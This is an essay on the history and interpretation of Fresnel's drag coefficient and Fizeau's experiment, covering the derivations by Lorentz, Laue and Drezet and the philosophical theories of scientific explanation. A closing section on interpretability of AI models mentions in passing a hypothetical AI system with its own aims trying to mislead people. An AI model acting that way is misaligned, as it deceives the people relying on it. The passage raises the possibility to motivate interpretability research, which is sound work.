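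Fresnel had published his formula 33 years before Fizeau's experiment, and Fizeau began his memoir with three rival hypotheses, none of which he regarded as established. The Wikipedia article *Fizeau experiment* gives the common account that physicists expected light to gain the full speed of the water, and that the apparent support for Fresnel's partial drag was "disconcerting to most physicists". The claim about what they expected is wrong, or at least much too simple. The article also says that Fizeau turned to air after water, but the null result in air was one of his reasons for trying water.

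The evidence for the unease is better, though the unease was more specific than the article suggests. In Fizeau's time some physicists thought Fresnel's mechanism too extraordinary to accept without direct proof. Others believed that a rival hypothesis could explain the same observations, or that some consequences of Fresnel's disagreed with experiment. Janssen and Stachel add another objection, that Fresnel's mechanism involved two kinds of ether, which Stokes's version avoided. From the 1870s the main complaint was that matter would have to drag a different amount of ether for each colour, and Duncan and Janssen report "strong reservations" among many physicists about this. These were objections to particular pictures of the ether, and the people who raised them mostly went on using the formula. Some of them, including Mascart, Veltmann and the German physicist Eduard Ketteler, put their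 disclaimers next to passages that stressed the formula's importance.

Weinstein goes further and calls the situation a crisis, "masked, rather than resolved" by the general acceptance of the formula. Few physicists seem to have seen it as one. Voigt wrote in 1887 that the optics of moving bodies attracted no wide interest, which he attributed to a shortage of reliable facts. Michelson and Morley were content with Fresnel's ether in 1886. They suggested treating each particle of matter and the ether condensed around it as a single body, so that one could say the rest of the ether never moves. This makes the picture easier to describe but does not explain how much ether a particle should hold when red and violet light pass it together.

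Some physicists kept looking for a better mechanism. Voigt started again from the general theory of elasticity because he was dissatisfied with how earlier theories had used it. Michelson and Morley proposed a mechanism in a footnote, in which the ether stays at rest and light travels more slowly inside each molecule than in the gaps between them. Moving molecules carry the light along while it is inside them. Their calculation gave Fresnel's coefficient plus an extra term that grows as the molecules come closer together, and they thought it "more exact than Fresnel's". Their measurement gives it little support. The molecules of water lie close together, so the extra term should have raised the coefficient noticeably above Fresnel's value of 0.437, but they had measured 0.434.

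Mascart, by contrast, concluded from his experiments that optical phenomena cannot reveal a body's absolute motion, only relative motions. Janssen and Stachel describe this as an optical form of the principle of relativity. On this view, Fresnel's coefficient is part of what makes the principle true for light in glass and water, at least to first order in v/c. Veltmann wrote in 1873 that Fresnel's hypothesis was "nothing more than the necessary and sufficient condition" for applying the laws of light in resting bodies to moving ones. The calculation for the glass-filled telescope likewise determines how much speed the light must gain but not what causes the gain.

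According to Janssen, a number of physicists suggested giving up the search for a mechanism and accepting the coefficient as part of a general principle. He judges that Ketteler, Veltmann and Mascart were right, in hindsight, to use the formula and ignore Fresnel's explanation of it. They had set aside one account of what the ether did inside moving matter, but they still believed in the ether. In 1898 Lorentz named Ketteler and Veltmann as German supporters of the theory that the ether is at rest.

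By the end of the century, physicists were using Fizeau's result to judge new theories. In *A propos de la théorie de Larmor* (1895), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré listed conditions that any theory of electricity and magnetism in moving bodies ought to meet. The first was that it should account for Fizeau's experiments. He described Fizeau's finding as the partial dragging of light waves and did not mention a dragging of the ether. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz's 1890 theory fails this condition because Hertz assumed that the ether inside a body shares all of the body's motion, which means that light in flowing water should gain the water's full speed.

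## How the formula was finally explained

Hertz had assumed that moving matter carries the ether along completely. Lorentz separated the two, and the ether stays at rest in both of his derivations of Fresnel's coefficient, from 1892 and 1895. Laue's 1907 derivation does not use an ether.

### Lorentz's charged particles

The first derivation came from new work on dispersion. In the 1870s the German physicists Sellmeier and Helmholtz, among others, supposed that a transparent body contains small particles, each held near a fixed position as if by a spring, and that light sets them vibrating. Such particles respond most strongly to light near their natural frequency. This explained why the refractive index varies with colour, including the anomalous cases that the older theories could not explain. Lorentz assumed that the particles were electrically charged and treated light as an electromagnetic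 wave. In his theory, the ether has the same density everywhere, and the refractive index depends on the charged particles.

Lorentz's derivation takes up two chapters of a 190-page treatise. According to Janssen, he first spent 24 pages showing that light should travel at c/n in a material at rest, then 30 more deriving Fresnel's formula for a moving material.

Drezet, in *The physical origin of the Fresnel drag of light*, gives a shorter calculation with the same kind of model, which makes it easier to see where the extra speed comes from. In still water, the electric field of the light makes the charges vibrate. The waves they give off combine with the original wave, and the combined wave travels more slowly. The quantity n² − 1 measures the strength of this response. Now let the water move at speed v in the same direction as the light. The light's magnetic field pushes on the moving charges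 and slightly opposes the electric force, which weakens the total force by the factor 1 − nv/c. The charges are also running ahead of the wave, so fewer crests reach them each second, and this weakens the current they produce by the same factor again. If dispersion is ignored, an observer beside the pipe finds an index N for the moving water, where to this accuracy

N² − 1 = (n² − 1)(1 − nv/c)²

To first order in v/c, the speed of the light, c/N, is then c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v.

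In this account, light gains speed because moving water slows it slightly less than still water does, not because anything carries it. This also solves the problem with colours, since red and violet light can gain different speeds when no ether has to move with either. But the derivation needs Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism in an ether at rest, charged particles bound inside matter, and Newton's laws for their motion.

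### Local time

Three years later, in *Attempt at a Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Bodies*, Lorentz replaced the second of those long calculations with a change of variable, defining a "local time" for a body moving at speed v.

t′ = t − vx/c²

where t is ordinary time and x is the distance along the direction of motion from a fixed point in the body. Between the two ends of a metre-long instrument pointing along the Earth's motion, local time differs by about a third of a trillionth of a second.

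Lorentz showed that, to first order in v/c, the equations for light in a moving body have the same form as those for a body at rest if local time replaces ordinary time and slightly altered fields replace the real ones. An apparatus therefore produces the same pattern of light and dark whether it is at rest or moving. This argument applies to Arago's prism, Airy's water-filled telescope and the other first-order searches for the Earth's motion.

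Fresnel's coefficient follows in a few lines. A wave in a material at rest depends on time and position only through the combination t − nx/c. In the moving material it depends in the same way on local time, through t′ − nx/c, which is equal to

t − (n/c + v/c²)x

The wave therefore travels at 1/(n/c + v/c²) relative to the material, or c/n − v/n² to first order in v/c. Adding the material's speed v gives c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v.

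The only property of the material in this calculation is n. Weinstein (2012) notes in *Albert Einstein and the Fizeau 1851 Water Tube Experiment* that the calculation does not explicitly use electromagnetic theory, although Lorentz had used that theory to justify local time. Janssen points out that the calculation also assumes that a lamp or lens producing a certain pattern of light at rest will produce the corresponding pattern once it has been brought gently up to speed. Lorentz stated this assumption only some years later.

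Lorentz regarded the new derivation as a convenient shortcut. In the introduction to the same book, he wrote that the value of the coefficient could come only from "special assumptions about the nature of light vibrations", though he showed later in the book that deriving it takes few such assumptions.

Lorentz also came to doubt an apparent success, the rotation of polarized light that Fizeau had reported in 1859. He could not fully account for it with his theory, and he suspected an error in the observations. When a colleague asked Fizeau about them, Fizeau replied that he no longer considered them decisive.

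### Laue's rule for velocities

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, gave a physical meaning to local time, which Lorentz had used as an auxiliary variable. If someone travelling with a moving tube synchronizes clocks at its two ends, a stationary observer finds that the clocks disagree by vx/c², where v is the tube's speed and x is its length. To first order, local time is the time these clocks show.

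Because the two observers disagree about time, speeds do not simply add. If a passenger walks forward at speed w on a train moving at v, someone beside the track measures (w + v)/(1 + wv/c²). For trains the denominator is so close to 1 that nobody notices it. Laue, in *Die Mitführung des Lichtes durch bewegte Körper nach dem Relativitätsprinzip*, a note of two pages, applied the rule to light, which travels at c/n relative to the material:

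u = (c/n + v)/(1 + v/(cn))

When v is much smaller than c, dividing by 1 + v/(cn) is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − v/(cn). The result is c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v, plus terms of second and higher order in v/c.

In Fizeau's experiment, an observer drifting with the water at seven metres per second would measure the light's speed as exactly c/n. Simply adding the water's speed would make the light seven metres per second faster for someone beside the apparatus. But for that person, the drifting observer's clocks differ from one another by about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a second over the length of a tube. Correcting for this difference reduces the light's speed relative to the water by 3.9 metres per second, which leaves a gain of 3.1.

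Laue concluded that a moving body carries light along completely. Fresnel and Stokes had both tried to explain why the body carried light only partly, but the fraction in Fresnel's formula comes from adding the speeds in the wrong way. Laue wrote that physicists no longer needed an ether that passed through bodies without sharing their motion.

The derivation assumes the relativistic rule for adding velocities and a speed of c/n in the material at rest. Its algebra matches that of Lorentz's 1895 derivation, but *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025) argues that such similarities "conceal a decisive conceptual break". According to Weinstein, Einstein tried before 1905 to treat Fizeau's experiment in Lorentz's way while still assuming that velocities add in the ordinary way. His 1905 paper contains the relativistic rule but does not apply it to moving water.

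### Where the formula breaks down

Fresnel's formula and the exact rule give clearly different answers when the material moves at a large fraction of the speed of light. These are the values for light travelling in the same direction as the water, with n = 1.333 and no allowance for dispersion:

| Speed of the water | Speed of the light, exact rule | Speed of the light, Fresnel's formula |
|---|---|---|
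| 0.01c | 0.7545c | 0.7546c |
| 0.1c | 0.791c | 0.794c |
| 0.5c | 0.909c | 0.969c |
| 0.571c | 0.925c | 1.000c |
| 0.9c | 0.985c | 1.144c |

For water moving at half the speed of light, the exact rule gives the speed of light in the water, as a fraction of c, as (0.750 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.375) = 0.909, while Fresnel's formula gives 0.750 + 0.437 × 0.5 = 0.969. Fresnel's formula predicts light travelling faster than c when the medium moves faster than n/(n + 1) times c, where n is its refractive index. That limit is about 0.571c for water and 0.6c for common glass.

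No 19th-century experiment with flowing water could have revealed this. When the water flows at seven metres per second, the two predictions differ by about one twentieth of a micrometre per second, while the drag itself is about three metres per second. Even that difference would not have shown up in Fizeau's arrangement, because Fresnel's formula overestimates the speed of both beams by almost exactly the same amount and the bands respond only to the difference between the two speeds. The water would have had to flow at 20,000 kilometres per second for the error to reach 5 per cent of the drag, which was roughly the precision of the 1886 measurement.

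The Earth moves much faster than pumped water, and in 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for a second-order effect of its motion. They sent light out and back along two paths at right angles and compared the returning beams. If the Earth moves through an ether at rest, the trip along the direction of motion should take slightly longer than the trip across it. For arms of length L, the difference is about Lv²/c³. With one-metre arms, this is equivalent to a path difference of ten nanometres, about a fiftieth of a wavelength of green light, and turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should produce twice that change. Michelson and Morley found no such effect. Michelson had already reported a null result in 1881, but Janssen and Stachel note that his experimental error was about half the size of the effect he expected.

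The 1887 experiment tested the motionless ether that Fresnel's formula had protected. It did not test the formula directly, because the light travelled through air, which hardly drags it at all. Fresnel's coefficient cancels the first-order effects of the Earth's motion, but not a second-order effect between two beams in air. To explain why the experiment found no such effect, George Francis FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion. The required shrinkage is v²/2c² of the body's length, or about six centimetres for the whole Earth. Lorentz later had to assume that forces, masses and the periods of processes also depend on speed. Janssen and Stachel point out that these effects were exceptions to Newtonian mechanics in his theory, while in relativity they are normal.

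### The correction for dispersion

Fresnel's formula also has a first-order error, which physicists could measure much sooner. Using a separate refractive index for each colour does not remove it. Lorentz noticed that this is because moving water receives each colour at a slightly different frequency from the one the lamp emits. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren sound lower as it moves away.

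Light travelling with the current reaches the water at a slightly lower frequency. Water has a slightly lower index at lower frequencies, so this light travels a little faster than Fresnel's formula predicts. Light travelling against the current reaches the water at a higher frequency and travels a little slower. Both changes increase the difference between the beams, so the coefficient becomes

f = 1 − 1/n² − (λ/n)(dn/dλ)

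where λ is the wavelength and dn/dλ is the rate at which the index changes with wavelength. In water the index falls as the wavelength increases, so the last term adds to the drag. For yellow sodium light, Lorentz calculated 0.451 instead of 0.438. This made the agreement with Michelson and Morley's 1886 measurement slightly worse. He suggested that their observations might not have been precise enough to count against it.

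The Dutch physicist Pieter Zeeman, who had shared the 1902 Nobel Prize with Lorentz, set out to settle the question. In *Fresnel's coefficient for light of different colours*, Zeeman (1914) put the total change in the light's speed at about one part in fifty million for water moving at about five metres per second. He needed to measure a correction of only a few per cent of that change. He used one colour at a time, and because the violet bands were too faint to observe by eye, he photographed them with exposures of five to seven minutes. To keep the flow steady for that long, he connected his apparatus to Amsterdam's water main with the city's permission. The bands still drifted and tilted until he had rebuilt the apparatus twice.

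Maas and Pimentel (2016), in *Zeeman en Einstein*, give his final results for water:

| Wavelength (nanometres) | Fresnel's formula | With Lorentz's correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.443 | 0.464 | 0.465 |
| 458 | 0.442 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 546.1 | 0.439 | 0.454 | 0.451 |
| 687 | 0.435 | 0.447 | 0.445 |

The measurements differ from Lorentz's values by at most 0.003 and from Fresnel's by 0.010 to 0.022. Einstein wrote to Zeeman that the work had filled an unpleasant gap.

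Zeeman then turned to solids. Between 1919 and 1922 he measured the drag in quartz and glass rods that a machine drove back and forth at about ten metres per second. The first time the machine ran at full speed, a glass rod broke loose and smashed much of the apparatus. In glass, 83 observations gave a shift of 0.242 of a band, with an error of 0.004. Lorentz's correction accounted for 0.028 of the expected shift, so the uncorrected formula could not fit. Zeeman published a summary of all this work in 1927. Maas and Pimentel see little scientific reason for the experiments on solids and think the technical challenge attracted him. But in 1914 Zeeman had cited a rival formula by the physicist Gustav Jaumann that gave nearly Fresnel's value for water and very different values for some other materials, which was at least one reason to test more than water.

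Zeeman's results do not favour relativity over Lorentz's theory, because both include the correction. In Laue's derivation, the correction comes from using the value of n for the frequency that the moving body receives. Physicists had known about the Doppler effect since the 1840s, so users of Fresnel's formula could have found this limit to its accuracy without any theory of the ether.

### Did the drag need a mechanism?

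A dynamical explanation of the drag appeals to forces and the things they act on, while a kinematic one appeals only to how different observers' measurements of distance, time and speed are related. Janssen argues that Laue's derivation showed the kinematic explanation to be correct, and that looking for a dynamical one had been a mistake. In his view the coefficient "carries no information whatsoever about the physics of light in transparent media", except that the light obeys the same rules of space and time as everything else. The refractive index n depends on the material, but someone who already knows n learns nothing more about the material from the drag.

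Physicists in the 1890s were therefore wrong to treat Lorentz's first derivation as evidence for his theory of matter, since any theory consistent with relativity would have given the same coefficient. Later history supports Janssen on this point. Within about two decades, early quantum theory had undermined Lorentz's account of dispersion, but the drag formula did not have to change.

Janssen nevertheless defends the 1892 derivation against the historian John Norton, who called it "quite unilluminating". For nearly 75 years nobody had given a coherent physical account of the drag, and Lorentz showed that it was possible. His treatment of materials at rest was also an important advance in the theory of dispersion. Lorentz did not realize that his account was only one of several possible ones, but Janssen does not think this makes it much less of an achievement.

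Drezet goes further and argues that the drag is essentially independent of relativity, which matters only at second order. He pictures light as travelling at c between atoms and pausing whenever an atom absorbs it. In still water with n = 1.333, light spends three quarters of its time travelling and one quarter absorbed. If the water moves, the atoms carry the absorbed light forward, which adds 0.25 of the water's speed. The next atom is moving away, so the light spends slightly more time travelling at full speed, which adds another 0.19. The total is 0.44, Fresnel's value.

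Drezet's calculation is consistent with Laue's. Drezet describes the light from the viewpoint of an observer beside the pipe throughout, so he never has to compare clocks. Laue starts with the speed that someone moving with the water would measure, and has to convert it to the speed measured beside the pipe. Drezet says that his work clarifies the relativistic derivation and does not invalidate it. He obtains the same coefficient for sound pulses in a moving tube and for light zigzagging between moving mirrors. These varied examples support Janssen's claim that the details of the material do not matter, although each also contains a real process that delays the wave.

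The philosopher of physics Harvey Brown denies that space-time can provide the explanation. In *Physical Relativity* (2005), he argues that moving rods contract and moving clocks run slow because of the laws governing their matter, and that the geometry of space-time summarizes this behaviour without causing it. On his view, Laue's derivation of Fizeau's result is correct but incomplete, because the derivation does not explain why the forces inside water and the laws of light all obey the same rule. Janssen and Brown could agree on every prediction about moving water and still disagree on this point.

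On either view, the people who wanted a mechanism were partly wrong about what they lacked. They asked how much ether a piece of glass carries, but no ether was involved, and the ordinary rule for adding speeds was wrong. They were still right that something was missing, because the formula had a limit that its users had no way to find. Every test involved speeds of 30 kilometres per second or less, and nothing in the formula shows that it fails at half the speed of light. Accepting Fresnel's or Stokes's mechanism would not have helped, since both lead to the same formula at any speed.

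A better mechanism would have given some warning that Fresnel's formula fails at high speeds. In Drezet's picture, light is either travelling at c or moving with an atom at the water's speed, v, so its average speed cannot exceed c however fast the water flows. For water moving at half the speed of light, the picture gives 0.929c even without relativity. That is still too high, but the error is only a third as large as with Fresnel's formula. Relativity adds two effects. The atoms hold the light for longer because moving processes run slow, and the moving water contracts. With both included, the same calculation gives 0.909c, in agreement with Laue's rule.

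## What philosophers say prediction lacks

A physicist in 1860 could accept Fizeau's measurement and use Fresnel's formula while doubting both Fresnel's and Stokes's accounts of the ether. He could calculate how far the bands would move when the water started to flow. Whether he would understand why they moved depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

In 1962 the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger described this kind of difficulty in general terms. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, retells his comparison of two questions, how high Mount Kilimanjaro is and why kettles hum just before the water boils. Someone who does not know the mountain's height can still think of many possible heights, one of which is right, but someone who does not know why kettles hum may be unable to think of any answer that fits what he already knows. Bromberger called it a "p-predicament"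 when a person believes that a question has a right answer but sees a decisive objection to every answer he can think of. By the mid-1870s many users of Fresnel's formula were in a p-predicament about why water carries light along, though not about how much.

### Deducing the result from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and statements about the particular circumstances. The laws must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. For example, a straight oar looks bent in water because of the law of refraction and because the oar is partly under the surface.

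A prediction has the same form as an explanation, since both deduce an event from laws and circumstances. We explain the event if we find those laws and circumstances after we know it has happened, and we predict it if we make the deduction before it happens.

Fizeau's experiment fits this pattern well. The law is Fresnel's formula, and the circumstances include the length of the tubes, the refractive index of water, the wavelength of the light and the speed of the flow. Together they imply a shift of about 0.20 of a band. On this account, a physicist who can predict the shift can also explain it.

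He cannot yet explain the formula. Hempel and Oppenheim held that we explain a law by deducing it from a more general one, as the wave theory does for the law of refraction. In 1860 the obvious candidates for a more general law were assumptions about the ether, which were false. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation's premises to be true, rather than just strongly supported by evidence, because they thought an explanation refuted by later evidence was never correct. Strictly applied, this requirement also excludes Fresnel's formula, unless the physicist states it as an approximation for slow-moving materials.

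Two well-known counterexamples suggest that a correct deduction is not enough to explain an event. In the first, a barometer's fall reliably precedes a storm. Someone who knows this can predict the storm, but the barometer's fall does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites the case as a correlation that falls short of a causal explanation.

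The other counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out in detail, concerns a flagpole of height h and its shadow of length s. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, then

h = s tan θ

With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow, using the same law. But the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, not the other way around.

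The drag coefficient raises a similar problem. A physicist can deduce from Fresnel's coefficient that the Earth's motion will not affect refraction, and can also deduce the coefficient from the absence of such an effect, as in the calculation for the glass-filled telescope. In 1860 a physicist would probably have said that the drag explains Arago's null result. After relativity, physicists had reason to reverse this explanation, because a general principle rules out any effect of the Earth's uniform motion, and the drag follows from that principle. Both deductions are valid, so we cannot tell from their logical form which fact explains the other.

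By 1965 Hempel defended only half of the symmetry between explanation and prediction. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he still maintained that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven had objected that syphilis explains paresis, which only people with syphilis develop, but doesn't let us predict it, because most of them never do. Hempel replied that this is like explaining a lottery win by pointing out that the winner had bought a ticket. But he called the converse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, "open to question". Measurements can give us good reason to expect a metal's electrical resistance to rise with temperature without telling us why it does.

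Hempel thought such predictions lack a general principle, and he illustrated the difference with a story from Galileo. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees. Galileo deduced this from his laws of motion, which make the range proportional to sin 2a, where a is the angle of the barrel. He could also deduce that shots at 40 and 50 degrees land equally far away, which perhaps nobody had noticed. Fresnel's formula resembles Galileo's theory in that it applied to flowing water decades before anyone measured the effect. But physicists in 1860 were like the gunners, because they had no accepted principle from which to deduce the formula.

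### Asking what an intervention would do

James Woodward's account shows why a barometer reading can predict a storm without explaining it. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), one quantity causes another if an intervention that could affect the second only through the first would change the second. An explanation must therefore not only imply what happened but also show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. Pushing a barometer's needle down does not bring a storm. Cutting off part of a flagpole shortens its shadow, but blocking the shadow with a board leaves the pole's height unchanged.

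Fresnel's formula passes this test. It implies that if the water flowed at 3.5 metres per second instead of seven, the light would gain about 1.5 metres per second instead of 3.1. Reversing the flow would turn the gain into a loss. Replacing the water with glass of index 1.5, moving at seven metres per second, would raise the gain to 3.9. Fizeau's experiments had supported some of these predictions by 1860. On Woodward's account, the physicist can therefore explain why the light gains that much speed without knowing what happens inside the water.

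How well a relationship explains something depends partly on how wide a range of changes it holds over. Hooke's law, that a spring's force is proportional to its extension, fails if the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range but fails where general relativity's effects become important. Fresnel's formula works at any speed a 19th-century pump could produce but gives the wrong answer at half the speed of light. Relativity gives the right answer in both cases, so it explains more.

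Fresnel's mechanism also appeared to answer extra what-if questions. It implied that a material with the same refractive index but no excess ether would not drag light at all. Nobody could carry out that intervention. Such answers add to understanding only when they are right, and this one was not, because there is no ether.

### Finding the parts that produce the effect

Wesley Salmon held what he called an "ontic" view, that explanations are structures in the world that scientists try to discover. An explanation may include the causal history that led to an event and the internal mechanism that makes a thing behave as it does. Philosophers who developed the idea from the 1990s onwards, mostly with examples from biology, describe a mechanism as organised parts that interact to produce an effect.

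On this view, the physicist has no explanation of the drag, and accepting Fresnel's mechanism would not give him one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a similar example, in which someone claims that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This claim describes a chain of causes, as a mechanism should, but it is not an ontic explanation if the ether does not exist.

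The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes between describing a phenomenon and explaining it. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), he gives Snell's law as an example of description because it specifies how much light bends on entering water but not why it bends. Fresnel's formula would be a description in the same sense. For mechanists such as Craver, even a correct causal claim may leave the mechanism unexplained. A clinical trial, for example, can show that a drug cures a disease without showing how.

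Craver also applies this standard to accounts that describe the parts in some detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse includes channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but it does not identify the molecules that open and close them. Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch". Lorentz's charged particles of 1892 could count as a sketch of how moving water affects light, but Fresnel's two portions of ether could not, because neither existed.

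Other philosophers object that extra detail does not always improve an explanation. The drag is a good example. Apart from the correction for dispersion, any two transparent materials with the same refractive index have the same drag coefficient, so the differences between their molecules cannot explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a comparable case, in which magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain this by showing that most of the physical differences between them do not matter there.

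Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), proposes removing from a causal account everything that makes no difference to the result. For the drag, this removes the atoms and springs and leaves the speed of light in the material, the speed of the material and the way the two combine. We would still need to explain why water, glass and quartz all follow the same formula, since it would be a strange coincidence if they did so for unrelated reasons. The physicist of 1860 could not rule out such a coincidence, even with a detailed mechanism for water alone.

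### Using a theory with skill

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and comes from an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing an exact calculation.

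A physicist in 1860 could do this with Fresnel's theory. If a material hardly bends light, it has hardly any excess ether and so hardly any drag. The more it bends light, the closer the drag comes to the material's full speed, without ever reaching it. De Regt does not require a theory to be true, so on his account someone who reasoned with Fresnel's ether in 1860 could have understood the drag. This became harder to argue in the 1870s, after Veltmann showed that each colour would need its own amount of ether.

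The physicist who doubts the ether has a less certain claim to understanding. He can draw the same rough conclusions from the formula alone, but de Regt requires an explanation based on a theory, and one formula hardly counts as a theory. His claim is stronger if he also knows how the formula fits with aberration and Arago's null result.

De Regt's account correctly distinguishes someone who can use a formula intelligently from someone who only puts in numbers. Its weakness is that two people can reason equally well with different theories even when only one of the theories is true. Hempel and Salmon would say that the person with the false theory only seems to understand.

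### Doing without hidden causes

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe hidden reality. The French physicist Pierre Duhem is often counted as an instrumentalist. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he argued that a physical theory should represent many experimental laws as simply and exactly as possible, by deducing them from a few principles, and that it is not an explanation. He left the search for the reality behind the laws to metaphysics, and he did not want physics to depend on the outcome.

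In Duhem's view, a physicist would lose nothing by giving up the search for the ether inside glass, but would still have work to do, because Fresnel's formula was one law, not a system linking many laws. Duhem also believed that a good theory gradually approaches a "natural classification", an arrangement that reflects real relations between things, so he was less of an instrumentalist than his rejection of explanation suggests.

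Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists can accept such a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things such as the ether. Unlike a strict instrumentalist, he takes statements about the ether literally, as true or false.

Van Fraassen regards an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. If someone asks why light gained 3.1 metres per second instead of 1.5, the physicist can point to the speed of the water. If someone asks why it gained 3.1 instead of the full seven, he can cite the refractive index, though this will not satisfy a listener interested in causes. Van Fraassen applies the same idea to the flagpole problem in a story about a man who builds a tower of a particular height so that its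 shadow will reach a certain terrace. There, the length of the shadow helps explain the height of the tower. Critics reply that the man's plan, not the shadow, determined the height.

On this view, the physicist can achieve what science aims at without a mechanism, but his formula must be right about everything observable, including the results of experiments that nobody has performed. Fresnel's formula doesn't meet this requirement because it is wrong at high speeds.

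### Einstein's two kinds of theory

In *What Is The Theory Of Relativity?*, a letter to *The Times* of London, Einstein (1919) divided physical theories into constructive and principle theories. A constructive theory explains complicated phenomena in terms of simpler parts that scientists suppose to exist. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, explains heat and diffusion by the movements of molecules. In a principle theory, scientists start from general facts learned from experience and work out what any process must be like if those facts hold.

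Einstein's example of a principle theory was thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that perpetual motion is impossible. Physicists can deduce from its principles that an engine working between 400 and 300 kelvin can convert at most a quarter of the heat it absorbs into work. The limit is the same whether the engine uses steam, air or a fluid nobody has tried.

Relativity is also a principle theory. In 1907, Laue derived the drag coefficient from its rule for adding velocities, without describing what water is made of. Lorentz's first derivation was constructive because it started with charged particles. Both give Fresnel's coefficient, but Laue's also shows why the same result holds for every material. Physicists came to accept Laue's explanation, which they would have had to reject if they had required a mechanism.

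Einstein, however, thought that people who claim to understand something in nature "invariably mean that a constructive theory has been found" for it. Taken literally, this means that principles alone do not provide understanding, so Laue's derivation does not let us understand the drag. Lorentz's 1892 theory would do better, although quantum theory later replaced its model of matter.

Einstein gave no argument for this remark, which is about how people use the word "understanding". Brown's view that relativity leaves the behaviour of matter unexplained fits the remark, but Janssen's defence of the kinematic explanation does not. Einstein also thought that constructive theories are more complete, adaptable and clear, while principle theories have more secure foundations. The history of the drag formula supports him on the security of principle theories, since the formula outlasted every particular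 model of how the drag worked.

Besides yielding the formula, Laue's derivation connected the drag to the behaviour of clocks and predicted what would happen at speeds where the formula fails. A physicist in 1860 had neither those connections nor a mechanism.

### The oracle and the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these ideas to AI. If we treat a neural network as a black box, they argue, its predictions are like an oracle's prophecies. The oracle gives no reasons, so we can believe a prophecy only because earlier ones came true or because we have other grounds for trusting the oracle. If an AI system recommended buying a company's shares, the buyer would want reasons that concern the company's business, particularly if the system might have its own aims and be trying to mislead people.

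They think a network already contains the explanation of its own predictions, because during training it develops the internal representations and computations that produce its answers. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations in each layer of the network, so matching the final answers is not enough. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for testable accounts that trace real causes inside the network step by step.

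The comparison with an oracle shows that trust in an unexplained prediction has to rest on something outside the prediction, such as a track record. It does not show that everyone who predicts without a mechanism lacks understanding. An oracle gives separate answers and no way to work out the next one. Physicists also trusted Fresnel's formula largely because of its record, but they could use it to work out what would happen if they changed the water's speed or replaced the water with glass.

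Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, meaning a short description from which a person can reproduce past observations or predict new ones. Fresnel's formula does very well by that measure. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a compressed computer file does not usually help anyone understand its contents.

Trust in a mechanism also depends on successful predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept an account as probably faithful if it correctly predicts activations throughout the network and the effects of intervening on them. This test is harder than predicting only the final output, because there are more ways to fail.

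Their comparison with a zero-knowledge proof is a better argument that certainty and understanding are different. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he did. If she were only guessing, her chance of being right 20 times running would be less than one in a million. If she is right every time, the man has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, but he does not know how.

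Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has too many possible inputs for a behavioural account to cover individually. The account must either leave some out or group them together, and either way it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. This is a reasonable warning about reliability, but an account that is unreliable in new conditions can still provide some understanding of familiar ones, as Hooke's law does for springs.

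To support the claim that networks contain explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument for believing in the things that scientific theories describe. According to that argument, a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They argue that a network, likewise, could hardly predict so well unless its internal representations corresponded to something in the world. Fresnel's theory is an awkward case for this argument because it correctly predicted the approximate size of Fizeau's shift 33 years in advance, even though the ether it described does not exist.

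Posner and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which Vafa and others trained neural networks on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted the orbits accurately, but tests found no sign that they had learned Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model rather than the world.

This objection does not refute the narrower claim that a network's internals contain an explanation of the network's own behaviour. The ether did not exist, but the network's computation does, and researchers can examine it. They may still be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that people can, and they present it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true.

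They also say that their definition only marks out one kind of research and does not imply that other kinds are worthless. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretation" more broadly. It can mean explaining a network's internal operations or making sense of the overall function from its inputs to its outputs. Fresnel's formula would be an interpretation of the second kind.

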